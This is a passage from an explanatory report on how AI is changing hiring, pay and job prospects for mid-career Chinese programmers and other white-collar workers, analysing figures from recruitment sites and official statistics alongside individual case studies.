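Some recruiters argued in 2026 that AI was making older workers more valuable, because they know enough to give an AI good instructions and notice its mistakes. 虎嗅网's *35岁+的职场人，正在被AI重新定价* (2026) cites figures from Maimai, a Chinese networking site similar to LinkedIn. That spring, over 70% of vacancies asked for at least three years' experience, and vacancies for people with less than a year fell by about 20%. *情况又变，35岁成香饽饽了* (任, 2026) reports that the recruitment site Liepin found 32.93% of new vacancies from January to July asked for five to ten years' experience.

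These figures are bad news for beginners, but not necessarily good news for Fei. They don't help a 40-year-old much, because someone who graduates at 22 has three years' experience at 25 and ten at 32, so an employer could require either and still hire nobody over 35. 任 also notes that 35 is a prime age for a lawyer but may no longer be young for a programmer, whose technology changes faster.

The same article describes a Stanford study of millions of American workers, which found that employment among people aged 41 and over often grew in occupations where AI mostly assisted people instead of doing the task. That is encouraging, but it is only a correlation, and it comes from a country where employers generally can't advertise an age limit.

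虎嗅网's *55岁程序员找工作记* (2026) describes how a 55-year-old programmer known as Lao Cao, much older than Fei, found a job after his 13th company in 31 years laid him off in March 2026. He spoke to six or seven companies in about a month. Headhunters grew reluctant to contact him because some internet companies wanted even their marketing directors to be under 42.

A company that helps other businesses use AI then hired Cao. When its boss asked what value he would bring, Cao said that he could work out what a project would cost and earn, that he could write the code himself or lead a team, and that he knew both hardware and software. He believes the first answer got him the job. A friend wrote the article after hearing the story over lunch, and it was worth writing about because 55-year-old programmers so rarely get hired. Still, his case shows that some employers will pay for experience if the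 applicant can explain its value in terms of money.

### Unemployment, vacancies and pay

Official unemployment figures look reassuring for people of Fei's age. In October 2026 the urban rate was 5.1%. 东方财富网's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) gives 17.2% for people aged 16 to 24, 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29, and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59. The rate for the oldest group had not changed for four months, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable* (2026).

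The 3.9% unemployment rate covers every occupation, so a bad year for programmers might not show up in it. Unemployment rates also normally leave out people who aren't looking for work, which may include Fei during his break. A programmer who takes a much worse job still counts as employed.

Competition for technology jobs seems to have eased a little. Maimai counted 1.79 candidates per vacancy in the first two months of 2026, down from 2.24 a year earlier, according to gmt8press' *The pressure of spring recruitment competition has eased somewhat* (2026). Maimai's figures cover the "new economy", a broad group of businesses that use the internet, big data or AI. There seem to be no public figures on vacancies for ordinary programmers alone.

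The figure that got the most attention came from Maimai, which reported that new AI-related job postings from January to July 2026 were up 789% from the same months of 2025. Xinhua repeated it in its article on the government's October opinion. That is almost nine times as many postings, but how many jobs were added depends heavily on how many were posted in 2025.

China Daily's *AI acumen a must-have for tech jobs* (2026) reports that AI-related jobs made up 32.62% of all new postings in the 2026 period. For every 100 postings in 2026, then, the number of AI-related postings a year earlier was

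32.62 ÷ 8.89 ≈ 3.7

The rest of the calculation depends on the growth in postings of every kind, which gmt8press' *From January to April 2026, the number of AI job positions increased* (2026) puts at 22.6% for the first four months of the year. What follows assumes that rate held until July.

| New postings, with the 2026 total set at 100 | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
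| AI-related | 3.7 | 32.6 | +789% |
| All other | 77.9 | 67.4 | −13% |
| Total | 81.6 | 100 | +22.6% |

AI-related postings multiplied, but other postings may have fallen by about 13%. They fell unless total postings grew by more than 41%. If they did fall, a programmer who looked only for non-AI jobs would have found fewer vacancies in a year when headlines reported a hiring boom.

Part of this shift is probably relabeling. If a company adds "must use AI tools" to an old job description, the job may move from the second row to the first even though the same people could do it. Without relabeling, the growth is hard to believe. Jiemian's *China's AI hiring boom sees surge in non-technical roles* reports that AI postings on Maimai had already risen more than tenfold in the same months of 2025. Together, the two rises would mean roughly ninety times as many AI postings in two years.

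The average monthly salary in new AI postings rose by only 2.74%, from 61,474 to 63,160 yuan, according to 财新网's *脉脉：前7月新经济行业新发AI岗位数量增长790%* (2026). Pay would probably have risen faster if companies had urgently needed nine times as many AI specialists. More likely, many of the new postings were for more ordinary, lower-paid jobs, or enough people applied to keep pay down.

Zhaopin reports much smaller increases than Maimai. *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*, a June 2026 Caixin investigation by Sangdan Baimu and Tang, reports that demand for AI engineers on Zhaopin rose by 17% in the first quarter, and demand for jobs that need skills with large language models by 73%. Webull relays a Zhaopin report in which jobs in the AI industry grew by 10.6% in the first half of the year. The number of companies recruiting grew by 24.8%, so the average company was offering fewer jobs. That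 report counts jobs in one industry, while Maimai counts AI-related jobs in many, which could explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

### Would a mid-level programmer qualify?

A mid-level programmer would have a reasonable chance at many of the AI jobs on Maimai, though not at the famous ones. About 61% of the postings were for developing AI applications, and another 14% were for using AI to make a business more efficient. Only about a quarter were for work on the underlying technology, such as language models. Lin Fan, Maimai's chief executive, told China Daily that most companies have little need for researchers who earn 10 million yuan a year. They want people who can build AI agents and fit them into the way a business works.

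Someone has to connect the model to the company's database, decide what it may change, test it, and repair it when it fails. A programmer who has maintained business software for 15 years already knows how to do most of this and could probably learn the rest in months. The fastest-growing job that China Daily mentions is the forward-deployed engineer, who gets AI systems running in a customer's business. Postings for it rose by 1,523%. The job should suit people like Cao who can talk to a customer about costs.

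Age may be an obstacle to getting an AI job too. Companies with more than 1,000 employees posted nearly two-thirds of these jobs, and Luo and colleagues found age limits most often at the largest companies. Companies with fewer than 100 employees may be a better place for a 40-year-old to start looking. They posted only about 12% of the AI jobs, but their postings grew fastest, by 1,041%.

Lin also told 澎湃新闻 that technology companies would hire almost only AI talent in 2027 (*脉脉：新经济行业上半年新发AI岗位量同比增长789.47%*, 2026). He runs a recruitment platform and has an interest in making the market sound urgent. His forecast could come true without much change in the work if companies start to call every programmer "AI talent".

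### What other people did next

Wu Qiong, a data analyst, took a 30% pay cut to leave the AI business for a job in traditional manufacturing. Her name is a pseudonym, as are those of the other workers in the Caixin investigation. She had worked at a web-development company that had turned to AI a year earlier and failed to make a profit. At her boss's request, she had used AI to automate her own reports. In April the company closed her department of 50 people.

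Li Meng, a 35-year-old designer, found that employers had merged visual design, video editing, social media and AI images into one job, which paid 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month instead of about 10,000. They also expected ten-day projects in five days. If she worked twice as fast, she would earn 60–75% less per project than before.

Programming jobs may be merged with other jobs in the same way. An intern at a technology company told Sangdan Baimu and Tang that product managers there now had to learn AI coding tools and add code to the product themselves. Programmers applying for work may then be competing with product managers, who used to write instructions for programmers.

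Freelance programming pays less than it used to. Qin, a freelancer in Shandong with more than ten years' experience, told the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that a project that paid 10,000 yuan in 2021 now brings him about 5,000, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn. Clients tell him that AI can write code for free, or they make a rough version with AI and pay him to fix it. If AI halves the hours he spends on each project, he earns as much per hour as before, but he needs twice as many projects to earn the same each month.

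| Person | Earlier work | What came next | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei Zhaojun | Programmer | Short videos | Not a living |
| Lao Cao | Programmer | Job at a company that helps others use AI | Not reported |
| Qin | Freelance programmer | The same, often fixing AI's work | About half per project |
| Wu Qiong | Data analyst | Job in manufacturing | Down 30% |
| Li Meng | Designer | Looking for work | Offers 20–50% lower |
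| Du Qinchun | Part-time translator | Also helps train a translation AI | Trade's rates down by more than half |
| Wang Zhicheng | Scriptwriter | Own studio | Not reported |

Du, the translator in Chan and Fu's story, has more work for now because he helps to train an AI that translates. He may be helping to lower the price of his own work, as Wu did when she automated her reports. Zhaopin's vice president, Li Qiang, told Caixin that demand for translators fell sharply in 2024 but had begun to recover by 2026, with employers now looking for people who could also negotiate and look after clients.

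Learning AI tools does not guarantee a job. Xia Xue worked for a company that made micro dramas, and when it switched to AI-generated ones, she moved into AI video editing. The company still laid her off, because the tools had made the work easy enough for it to hire less experienced people for less money. Employers can likewise replace programmers who are skilled with coding agents if using one takes little training.

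Some programmers find no work for months. IANS's *AI disruption leaves China’s software workers facing layoffs, job insecurity* (2026) mentions a programmer with a master's degree who had been out of work for six months and had a mortgage of $2,400, or about 16,000 yuan. If that is her monthly payment, the 240,000 yuan severance in the earlier example would cover it for 15 months if spent on nothing else. IANS took the case from the Daily Mirror, the source of the doubtful figure of 130,000 layoffs, so the case deserves some caution.

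Interviews like these are good evidence of how something happens. Li Meng's account shows how pay can fall while the number of vacancies holds up, and Xia Xue's is enough to disprove the idea that anyone who learns AI is safe. But the interviews are very poor evidence of how often these things happen. Even if a reporter picked seven laid-off workers at random and none had found a job at their old pay, as many as 35% of all laid-off workers could still have found one, because at that rate the chance of picking seven who hadn't would be about 5% (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

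Reporters don't choose their subjects at random, and people who quickly found better jobs are probably under-represented. Only three people in the table are programmers, and Qin was a freelancer who had not been laid off. Wang resigned, so he had some choice about when to leave.

### Starting a business with AI

Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that people who have left traditional workplaces, or fear that AI will replace them, are often eager to try AI-based businesses and independent work. She called their interest "striking". She may well be right about the interest, but she gave no figures for how many people start such a business or earn a living from one.

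The closest example in the AP story is Wang, who at 32 started a studio that makes children's picture books. He treats AI as a tool like Microsoft Word. In his old job, he found that the scripts AI wrote were often repetitive and formulaic, so his new work depends on his own judgment, which AI can't easily copy yet. The story doesn't include his earnings.

Li Qiang of Zhaopin predicts that companies may eventually keep only 40% of their core staff as full-time employees and rely more on flexible labour. That could bring freelance programmers more customers, but many former employees would also be looking for work at the same time.

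Such a business may be hard to live on. In her remarks to the AP, He also said that almost anyone with AI tools can now do tasks that once needed special training, particularly in software and multimedia. A former programmer can therefore build an app alone in a few weeks, but so can many other people, including the customers. Qin's clients already try to do without him, and they pay him for the parts they can't get to work.
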